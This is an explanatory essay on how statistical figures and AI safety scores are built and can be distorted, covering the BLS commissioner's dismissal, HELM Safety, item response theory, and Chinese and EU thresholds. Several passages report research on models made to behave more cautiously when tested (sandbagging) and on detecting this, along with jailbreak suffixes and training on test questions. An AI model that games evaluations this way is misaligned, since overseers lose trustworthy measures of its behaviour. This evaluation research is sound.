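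Demortain complains that scholars have mostly studied one side or the other and rarely asked how the two fit together. Marx's case suggests part of an answer. He could use the British government's figures against British employers because the officials who collected them had reported what they found. Voters who want to know whether unemployment has risen under the present government likewise rely on an office which that government funds to report what it finds. Ministers gain more from changing a figure the more voters judge them by it.

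In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the officials in charge of the consumer price index. For years afterwards official inflation stayed near 10%, while private economists and some provincial statistical offices put it at 20% or more. The lower figure reduced the interest the government owed on bonds linked to the official index. The International Monetary Fund censured the country in 2013.

### Safeguards

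Statistical offices developed several defences. They announce publication dates months ahead, so a minister cannot hold back bad news until after an election. They restrict who may see a figure before its release, publish their methods, and leave the calculations to career staff. The United Nations set out shared standards in its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014. Under these ten principles, statistical agencies should publish impartially, choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, and explain those methods. They may comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. They must keep information about individuals confidential and use it only for statistics.

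The principles carry no penalties, and they do not mention how a government may appoint or dismiss a chief statistician. The European Statistics Code of Practice bars governments from dismissing one for reasons that compromise professional independence. American law gives less protection. The 1884 act that created the BLS gives its commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed". A 2018 law and the regulation that followed it, which specialists call the Trust Regulation, require statistical agencies to produce data free from undue influence, but the president can still dismiss the commissioner.

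### The dismissal of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. That afternoon President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers, while the unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households. Some employers reply late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate from the answers it has and revises it over the next two months. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025) explains that the commissioner does not help produce the estimates and does not see them until shortly before release. *The Value of Reliable Statistics*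 (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the revision as the 28th largest of 482 since 1985. Trump also accused McEntarfer of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help the Democrats, and cited a downward revision of about 818,000 jobs. But the bureau had announced that revision in August 2024, before people voted, when it could only have hurt the Democrats.

The administration has produced no evidence of manipulation. It also complained about management. A Labor Department official said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *‘You Will Mislead People’* that the department had learned of problems at the bureau from the media instead of from the commissioner. The bureau did have problems, including a shortage of money that had forced it to collect fewer prices for the consumer price index.

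Presidents' appointees had acted against statisticians before McEntarfer's dismissal. In 2005 the director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics lost his post after refusing to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops. The American Statistical Association found about eight articles on that case, but at least 86 news outlets that covered McEntarfer's dismissal in the first four days.

Bloom and colleagues tried to put a price on the damage. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy, and reasoned as follows:

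1. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week after, a rise of 126.8 points.
2. Past revisions of similar size suggested that the revision itself explained a little of this, which left 118.4 points.
3. Of 253 articles that week mentioning "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. The researchers attributed the same share, 18.6%, to the dismissal, or 22 points.
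4. Earlier research had associated a 90-point rise in the monthly index with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They scaled this down to 22 points and one week and applied it to the whole of GDP, which gave a loss of about $19 billion.

That is roughly 25 times the bureau's annual budget of $704 million. The direction of the effect is believable, but the amount is very uncertain. When the researchers instead divided the rise by comparing coverage of McEntarfer with coverage of a Federal Reserve governor who resigned the same day, they got $73 billion. The index also rises when newspapers write more about a dispute, even if no company changes its plans. One of the researchers, Erica Groshen, is a former BLS commissioner.

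Trump's first choice to succeed McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but the White House withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* (Smith) describes the post as the only political one in a staff of about 2,000. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he promised career staff would approve any change of method and the bureau would announce it in advance, with the supporting research. The engineers Porter describes had responded to distrust in much the same way, by committing themselves to rules.

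The bureau has continued to publish unwelcome figures. A few hours before the Senate vote, it announced the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the bureau announced a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. An agency adjusting its results to please the president would hardly have published these figures.

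An honest office can still measure badly if it lacks staff and data. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. In 2025 it stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown that year kept it from collecting household data for October, so for the first time in its history it published no unemployment rate for a month. The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Groshen told Mutikani she fears this will extend to statisticians, who do not make policy but whose numbers affect it.

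Legal protection has also weakened outside the BLS. In August 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau and the agency that calculates GDP, revised its policy on scientific integrity. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new version no longer bars officials from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. The Trust Regulation, however, still applies to the department's statistical agencies. The Census Bureau is preparing the 2030 count, which will decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

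## How many test results become one AI safety score

Like an unemployment rate, an AI safety score depends on what people ask, how they classify the answers and how they combine them. For a safety score, the questions are prompts, the messages a tester sends to a model. HELM Safety, which Stanford University researchers released in November 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can look up the grade for each reply. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *HELM Safety* that they wanted a common test because each developer was reporting its own narrow selection of tests. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but by March 2024 testers had used only 12 of them on leading models.

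### From prompt to average

HELM Safety combines five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the tester sends | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests for help with something harmful, such as an email persuading a named person to click on a link | Declining |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb | Declining |
| Anthropic Red Team | Messages from people who were trying to provoke harmful replies | Not going along with them |
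| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, mixed with harmful ones | Helping with the harmless ones and declining the others |
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a Christian or a Muslim seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb | Choosing the answer the text supports, here "I don't know" |

After choosing the requests, the tester has to decide how to present them to the model. HELM sends each HarmBench request unaltered. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the benchmark's creators had wrapped the requests in 16 methods of attack and used a different grader, so the two tests are rather different despite sharing a name. Kaiyom and colleagues tried one such attack, which adds a string of gibberish that can make a model comply. It lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 26% and changed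 their ranking. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.91 to GPT-4o mini's 0.85 on the plain requests, but 0.63 to GPT-4o mini's 0.77 under attack.

The next step is to grade the replies. A computer can check the multiple-choice answers in BBQ, but the other four benchmarks need a judgement about whether a reply is harmful. HELM uses two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for this and averages their ratings. The researchers chose these two partly because other candidates sometimes declined to grade offensive text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one weak model's replies to HarmBench. It tended to refuse when the replies were more harmful, so dropping the ungraded replies would have made the weak model look safer.

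The next decision is where to set the pass mark. The judges rate each reply on a five-point scale, and HELM gives partial credit. A later reanalysis of the grades, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. Suppose the five ratings are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and every reply gets the top rating from one judge and the second-best from the other. The model then scores 0.875 under HELM's rule and zero under the stricter one.

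HELM averages the grades within each benchmark and then takes the plain average of the five results. This gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size:

weight of one reply = 1 ÷ (5 × number of prompts in its benchmark)

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and HarmBench has 400, so one reply in SimpleSafetyTests affects the final score as much as four in HarmBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* reports that HELM uses 995 prompts for the red-team benchmark, so one reply in SimpleSafetyTests also counts as much as about ten in that benchmark. These weights depend only on the number of prompts in each set, even though some requests are more important than others.

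In a plain average, high scores on easy tests also offset a low score on a hard one. In results from November 2025, collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other four benchmarks. Its average was 0.84, and it would still have been 0.76 if the model had failed every HarmBench request.

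Anyone averaging test results must also decide how to handle missing or broken ones. In May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a BBQ accuracy of 0.00. Random guessing among three options would get about a third of the answers right, so a technical fault is a likelier explanation than prejudice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Gemini an average of 0.87, which is the mean of its other four results. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70. Leaving out a faulty result is reasonable, but Gemini's 0.87 then summarises a different set of tests from the 0.87 given on the same page for xAI's Grok 4.3.

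Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, so newer models will not appear there.

### Company grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, builds its index from expert opinion. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from the tests a company runs before release to its protection of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected the evidence, including HELM Safety results, and seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. The staff converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

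| Company | HELM Safety score of its model | Panel's score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | none | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.33 | F |

Alibaba Cloud has the best HELM score but one of the lower grades, because HELM tests how a model replies and the panel judges how a company behaves. Alibaba had published no safety framework, a developer's plan for managing severe risks, and it got an F for risk assessment. A panel can also consider events that no fixed set of prompts covers. xAI's model matched Google's on HELM, but xAI failed the domain on current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

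The weights are harder to find than HELM's. HELM Safety is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so it would determine 1/54 of a company's grade if the weights were equal. But the reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The letter grades also depend on how scores are rounded. The institute's results table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, while the accompanying text gives it a C+, which is worth 2.3. Rounding down produces every grade in the table, including OpenAI's C. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B− and raise xAI and DeepSeek from an F to a D−, leaving one failing company instead of three.

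### Estimating what the tests measure

An average of pass rates treats every request alike. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for examinations, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and to 192 AI models. Their main equation, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability that an AI model passes an item:

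P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the AI model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance of passing is one half. On an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 0 passes 27% of the time and a model with an ability of 2 passes 73%. If the discrimination is 3 instead, the figures are 5% and 95%, so the tester learns much more from a single reply. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the replies that the benchmark rewards, which on most of these benchmarks are refusals.

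The researchers estimated each AI model's ability on each of eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with a valid grade on every item, they then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many measurements. If safety were a single trait, one factor should have accounted for most of those correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

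They named the three factors to describe the benchmarks whose scores moved together. Refusal strictness covers three tests of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, along with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal. Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, a set of harmful requests called Do-Not-Answer. Contextual harm covers AdvBench, which is another set of harmful requests, and a benchmark on health. Some statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, so the researchers consider only "at least two" firmly established. A label such as "truthfulness" is their summary of a group of scores, and they have not shown that the factor predicts how truthful a model is in use.

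Among the models tested, those that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two tests rank models similarly. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for less over-refusal, were between −0.67 and −0.77. This does not prove that refusing harmful requests must conflict with answering harmless ones. Alibaba's model scored 0.99 on HarmBench and 0.97 on XSTest in HELM Safety, though XSTest is an easier test of over-refusal.

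An average that includes both kinds of test partly cancels itself out. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the mean of the three pairwise correlations is

(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) ÷ 3 = −0.18

Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard score raises this to 0.78. The three scores then agree, and 25 well-chosen items are enough to reproduce the ranking almost exactly. But the combined score now measures strictness, and a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests. Leaving the sign alone rewards both kinds of good behaviour, but the total then measures no single property. Statistics can reveal this choice, but someone has to make it by deciding how much a wrongly refused request matters.

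### Catching a model that is on its best behaviour

The same equation can help reveal whether a model behaves differently during a test. Sandbagging usually means doing badly on purpose, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the word for models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible during the test, which made the models look safer than usual. Some models were told to be cautious on every item, and others only in the category of harm where they were weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

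The detection method, called person-fit, checks whether a pattern of passes and failures is plausible for a model with the estimated ability. Suppose a model should pass each of two easy items 90% of the time and each of two hard items 10% of the time. The chance that it passes both easy items and fails both hard ones is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance of the opposite pattern is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second suggests that something is wrong.

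The researchers set the alarm threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on 171 ordinary models. At that threshold, the test caught 90% of the runs in which models were cautious only in their weakest category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because a model that is stricter on everything looks like an ordinary strict model. A second check, which compared a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of these runs.

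A 10% false-positive rate matters most when few models are sandbagging. If 10 models out of 200 sandbag selectively, the person-fit test will catch about nine of them and also flag about 19 of the 190 honest ones, so about two in three flagged models will be honest. The detection rates are based on about 30 runs for each kind of sandbagging, and all the models were following a written instruction. The researchers note that a model trained to evade such checks might vary its replies more cleverly.

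### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared benchmarks, while Stewart and colleagues examined just one, HELM Safety, using its published grades for 81 models. Stewart's team wanted to know whether any part of the suite measures a single attribute, which they called harmful refusal, meaning a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests.

Three of the five benchmarks were saturated, meaning nearly every model passed nearly every item. Even with the strict pass mark, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on the red-team prompts, SimpleSafetyTests, and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. In item response theory, the information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing and a is how sharply the item distinguishes between models. An item gives 0.25a² if the model has a 50% chance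 of passing it, but only about 0.02a² if the chance is 98%. A saturated test can still identify an unusually bad model, but it does little to distinguish the others.

HarmBench contains three types of request. Of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. To test whether a single ability could explain the results on all three, the researchers hid a fifth of the replies, fitted several equations to the rest, and compared how well each one predicted the hidden results. They scored each equation by its log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the equation gave to the actual result. A lower log-loss is better, and e^(−log-loss) converts it back into a typical probability.

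| Equation | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, all items discriminate equally | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

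The first row makes a single ability look worse than it is. A simpler equation with one ability did much better, which suggests that the more flexible one fitted badly. The fair comparison, which the researchers also treat as the main one, is between 0.322 and 0.258. Three abilities did better than one in all five repetitions, with different replies hidden each time.

Much of the difference comes from copyright. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on contextual ones, but ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. When they removed the copyright items and repeated the comparison, two abilities still predicted results better than one, but the log-loss fell only from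 0.293 to 0.278. That raises the typical probability assigned to the actual result by about one percentage point. The evidence for scoring copyright separately is therefore strong, but using a single score for the remaining requests loses little predictive accuracy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated HarmBench as measuring one ability, but they analysed 296 items, about as many as the benchmark has without copyright.

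Mixing the types of request can also distort comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar overall ability and found 13 items on which their pass rates still differed. When they matched the models separately within each type of request, only one such item remained. Some of the apparent differences may therefore come from adding unlike items together. But the researchers warn that matching within a type can hide a real difference between developers by counting it as a difference in ability.

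The sample limits all of these results because its 81 models are not independent. OpenAI made 21 of them and Anthropic made 11, and models from one company share training methods. Two language models supplied all the grades. The findings apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, which omits the original's attacks, and might differ if the attacks were included.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

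A benchmark's pass rate depends on how many prompts its designers chose to write on each subject, so it does not measure how often a company's product will do harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About two-thirds tested single exchanges, although people often talk with a chatbot at length.

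Yu and colleagues propose multiplying each failure rate by the prevalence of that kind of request in real use:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example takes Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. In two rows of their summary table, the listed product does not equal the share of requests not refused times the prevalence. For violence, the table lists a refusal rate of 80.6%, a prevalence of 0.79% and a product of 0.0115, but 0.194 × 0.0079 is 0.0015. For sexual content, it lists 84.8%, 5.93% and 0.0012, but 0.152 × 0.0593 is 0.0090. The fuller results in their appendix show that the refusal rates and products of the two rows were swapped. The corrected calculation is as follows.

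| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The plain average of the four refusal rates is 89.6%. Weighting them by prevalence lowers the average to 81.5%, because sexual content accounts for most of the queries and has the lowest refusal rate. Sexual content also accounts for 90% of the expected failures.

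These figures are rough because they are calculated as if the model refused real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. Many real requests are probably milder, and some may deserve an answer. The figures also give every failure equal weight. Expected failures on sexual content are about 1,000 times as frequent as those on self-harm, so a developer who ranks the two by frequency alone assumes that a bad reply about self-harm is less than 1,000 times as serious as one about sexual content. Yu and colleagues accept that frequency is only part of risk and suggest multiplying it by severity.

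Their own attempt to do this shows another complication. They tested models on invented conversations with American teenagers about mental health, and based their estimate of potential harm on how serious each situation was, how far the replies fell short and how many teenagers used each product. In situations involving a suicide attempt with injury, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each fell below a "good" standard in 12.5% of replies. The estimated harm was 14 times as large for OpenAI, mainly because they put its share of these users at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. That estimate would help a health authority decide where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two products would learn more from the failure rates.

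### When one number is enough

A composite can be useful without measuring a single trait. Gross domestic product adds the value of haircuts to the value of lorries, though no single underlying quality produces both. Stewart and colleagues similarly concede that a total can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. Someone who has to choose one model must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses somehow, and published weights are easier to criticise than an unstated impression.

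Averaging also reduces noise when the test results are correlated. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, abilities on the five benchmarks of harmful requests had an average correlation of 0.57. An average of those five depends less on the peculiarities of any one set of prompts.

The weights don't affect the ranking of two models when one scores higher on every benchmark. In the May 2026 HELM results, Alibaba's model did better than Mistral's on all five benchmarks, so any average with positive weights puts it ahead. The weights do matter for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Their averages were 0.80 and 0.81, but DeepSeek scored 0.49 on BBQ and 0.90 on XSTest, while GLM scored 1.00 and 0.46. If XSTest counted double, DeepSeek would lead 0.82 to 0.75. A buyer who compares these two by their averages is relying on HELM's decision to weight the benchmarks equally.

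A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model is safe enough. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot certify a model as safe because it does not cover every risk. Even on SimpleSafetyTests, where the requests are obviously harmful, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each wrote an email persuading strangers to hand over their money, although they refused every other request. Anyone who makes such a score a condition for release, whether by company rule or by law, needs a separate reason to believe that models above the threshold are acceptable.

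## How a score becomes an approval

China uses minimum safety scores to help decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets these minimums. Two government agencies issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

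The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But since August 2023 Chinese rules have required any public chatbot that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standard's introduction lists registration and testing among its purposes. A company applying to register submits its own assessment and test questions, and officials can then test the model with their own questions. The thresholds therefore matter enough in practice that some firms sell coaching to developers on how to pass. CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

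Forty-one organisations drafted the standard. They include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities, but also Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other companies whose products the standard covers.

### The Chinese question banks

A provider must build three banks of questions and add to them at least monthly. Testers then draw random samples from each bank.

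| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of replies | 2,000 questions | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of replies acceptable in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A reply is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A high score therefore partly measures political conformity, and a foreign buyer would be wrong to treat it as a measure of physical danger.

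The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, history and heroes, among other subjects, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot decline every question about Chinese politics. The content test then applies to the chatbot's answers.

Each test has its own pass mark, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another, as it can in HELM Safety's average. Within each test, though, the pass mark applies to an average over all subjects. A provider could include only the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism among the 2,000. A model that failed all 50 and passed everything else would score 97.5%. The refusal bank's minimum for that risk is 20 questions out of 500. A model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would pass on about 95% of random samples.

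The standard also gives examples of acceptable ways to make a model safer. One is to build a bank of questions that draw risky replies from the model, use it to optimise the model, and test the model again. This is ordinary safety work, but the test method has no rule to keep those questions out of the banks used for the assessment, so a developer can train its model on the test questions. The regulator's own questions help, as do monthly additions to the banks if whoever writes them does so without looking at the training set.

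### What a pass proves

Even with honest questions, a sample leaves room for luck. Suppose a model fails to refuse a share f of all the questions it ought to refuse. With 300 sampled questions and a 95% pass mark, it needs at least 285 refusals, so it can fail up to 15 times. If the questions are independent draws, its chance of passing is

P = Σ C(300, k) × fᵏ × (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 15

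where C(300, k) is the number of ways to pick which k questions the model fails. A provider that can take the test five times, with a fresh sample each time, passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − P)⁵.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing once | Chance of passing at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 98.5% |
| 93% | 10.3% | 41.8% |
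| 91% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

A model that refuses 93% of such questions is below the standard, but it passes about one time in ten. The test method sets no limit on attempts, and if the developer may keep trying, the model passes about four times in ten. The test does separate models that are further apart, since a model that refuses 91% almost never passes and one that refuses 97% almost always does.

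The five-attempt column assumes a large supply of fresh questions. If the provider keeps drawing from a single bank of 500 questions and the model refuses exactly 465 of them, each sample contains most of the bank, so luck matters less. A single attempt then passes 2.6% of the time, and at least one of five passes 12% of the time. A provider that writes its own bank can pass more reliably by writing easier questions than by resampling.

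A perfect result has limits too. The highest failure rate that would still produce 300 refusals out of 300 at least one time in twenty is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or just under 1%. At that rate, a million requests of the same kind would draw about 10,000 wrong replies. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need 2,995 questions and no failures. The standard's pass marks are far looser than this. A model that fails exactly 15 of 300 just passes, and its true failure rate could be as high as 7.6% by the same one-in-twenty rule.

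More questions would easily reduce this uncertainty, but the calculation assumes that the questions resemble what people will ask. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised this problem in a November 2026 research post on safety tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company pointed out that a model may handle a first message well but respond badly by the fifth, because people extract harmful information by gradually escalating their requests. Adding more single questions to a test would not reveal this failure.

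### Grades and certificates for buyers

Outside China, most published safety scores have no legal effect, and customers decide how much weight to give them. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for tests of computer speed, launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark sends a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve categories of hazard, and software flags the replies that break the benchmark's rules. The grade depends mainly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system that MLCommons built from two fairly safe, small, openly available models.

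| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference |
| Poor | More than three times the reference |

If the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its replies, a chatbot that broke them in 1.5% would be graded "good". If MLCommons later adopted a better reference that broke them in 0.8%, the same chatbot would drop to "fair" without having changed. Only "excellent" has a fixed threshold, and no system earned it at the launch. Such a strict grade is possible because the test uses so many prompts. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 12 times in 12,000, while a sample of 300 would usually contain no failures. Hidden prompts also make it harder to train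 for the test. But a refusal never counts as a violation, so a chatbot can improve its grade by declining harmless requests.

AIUC-1 certifies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. An outside auditor checks whether a company has the required safeguards under six headings, including security, reliability and accountability. Testers also attack the agent to see whether the safeguards hold. The certificate therefore depends on documents and procedures as well as test results. It lasts a year, and the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter. The certifier has some reason to be strict, because careless certificates could lead to costly insurance claims, but it also earns more by certifying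 more customers.

China has similar certificates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invites companies to submit models for testing, then issues certificates. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT reports most of its results without names, so customers often cannot tell which models did badly.

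### Europe lets developers choose the threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to complete a conformity assessment before selling an AI system for a use it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act does not fix the thresholds, so one maker of recruitment software could require 90% accuracy and another 95%, and both could comply if they could justify their choices.

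For most of these uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need independent approval, such as many medical devices. By putting a CE mark on recruitment software, the maker therefore takes legal responsibility for having met the requirements, but an official has not necessarily seen a test score. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

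Separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, have applied since August 2025. These rules do set one fixed threshold, at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", which its developer has to evaluate and reduce. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Computation is a convenient proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training ends.

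The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter define their own risk tiers, decide which are acceptable and explain why. Before release they send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, but they do not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can therefore challenge a threshold after a developer has set it, whereas the Chinese standard provides one in advance.

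### When the developer judges its own model

The most powerful models come from companies that mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Several of these companies have published capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities a model might have and the safeguards each would require. These thresholds concern what a model could do, so a high score is a warning. Companies sometimes act on these warnings. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra, after concluding from internal evaluations that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

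A test helps with such decisions only while models can fail it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of the ability to do AI research. The tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The employees were judging their own employer's product, and even if they had been a random sample of staff, their unanimous answer would be compatible with as many as about 17% of staff disagreeing.

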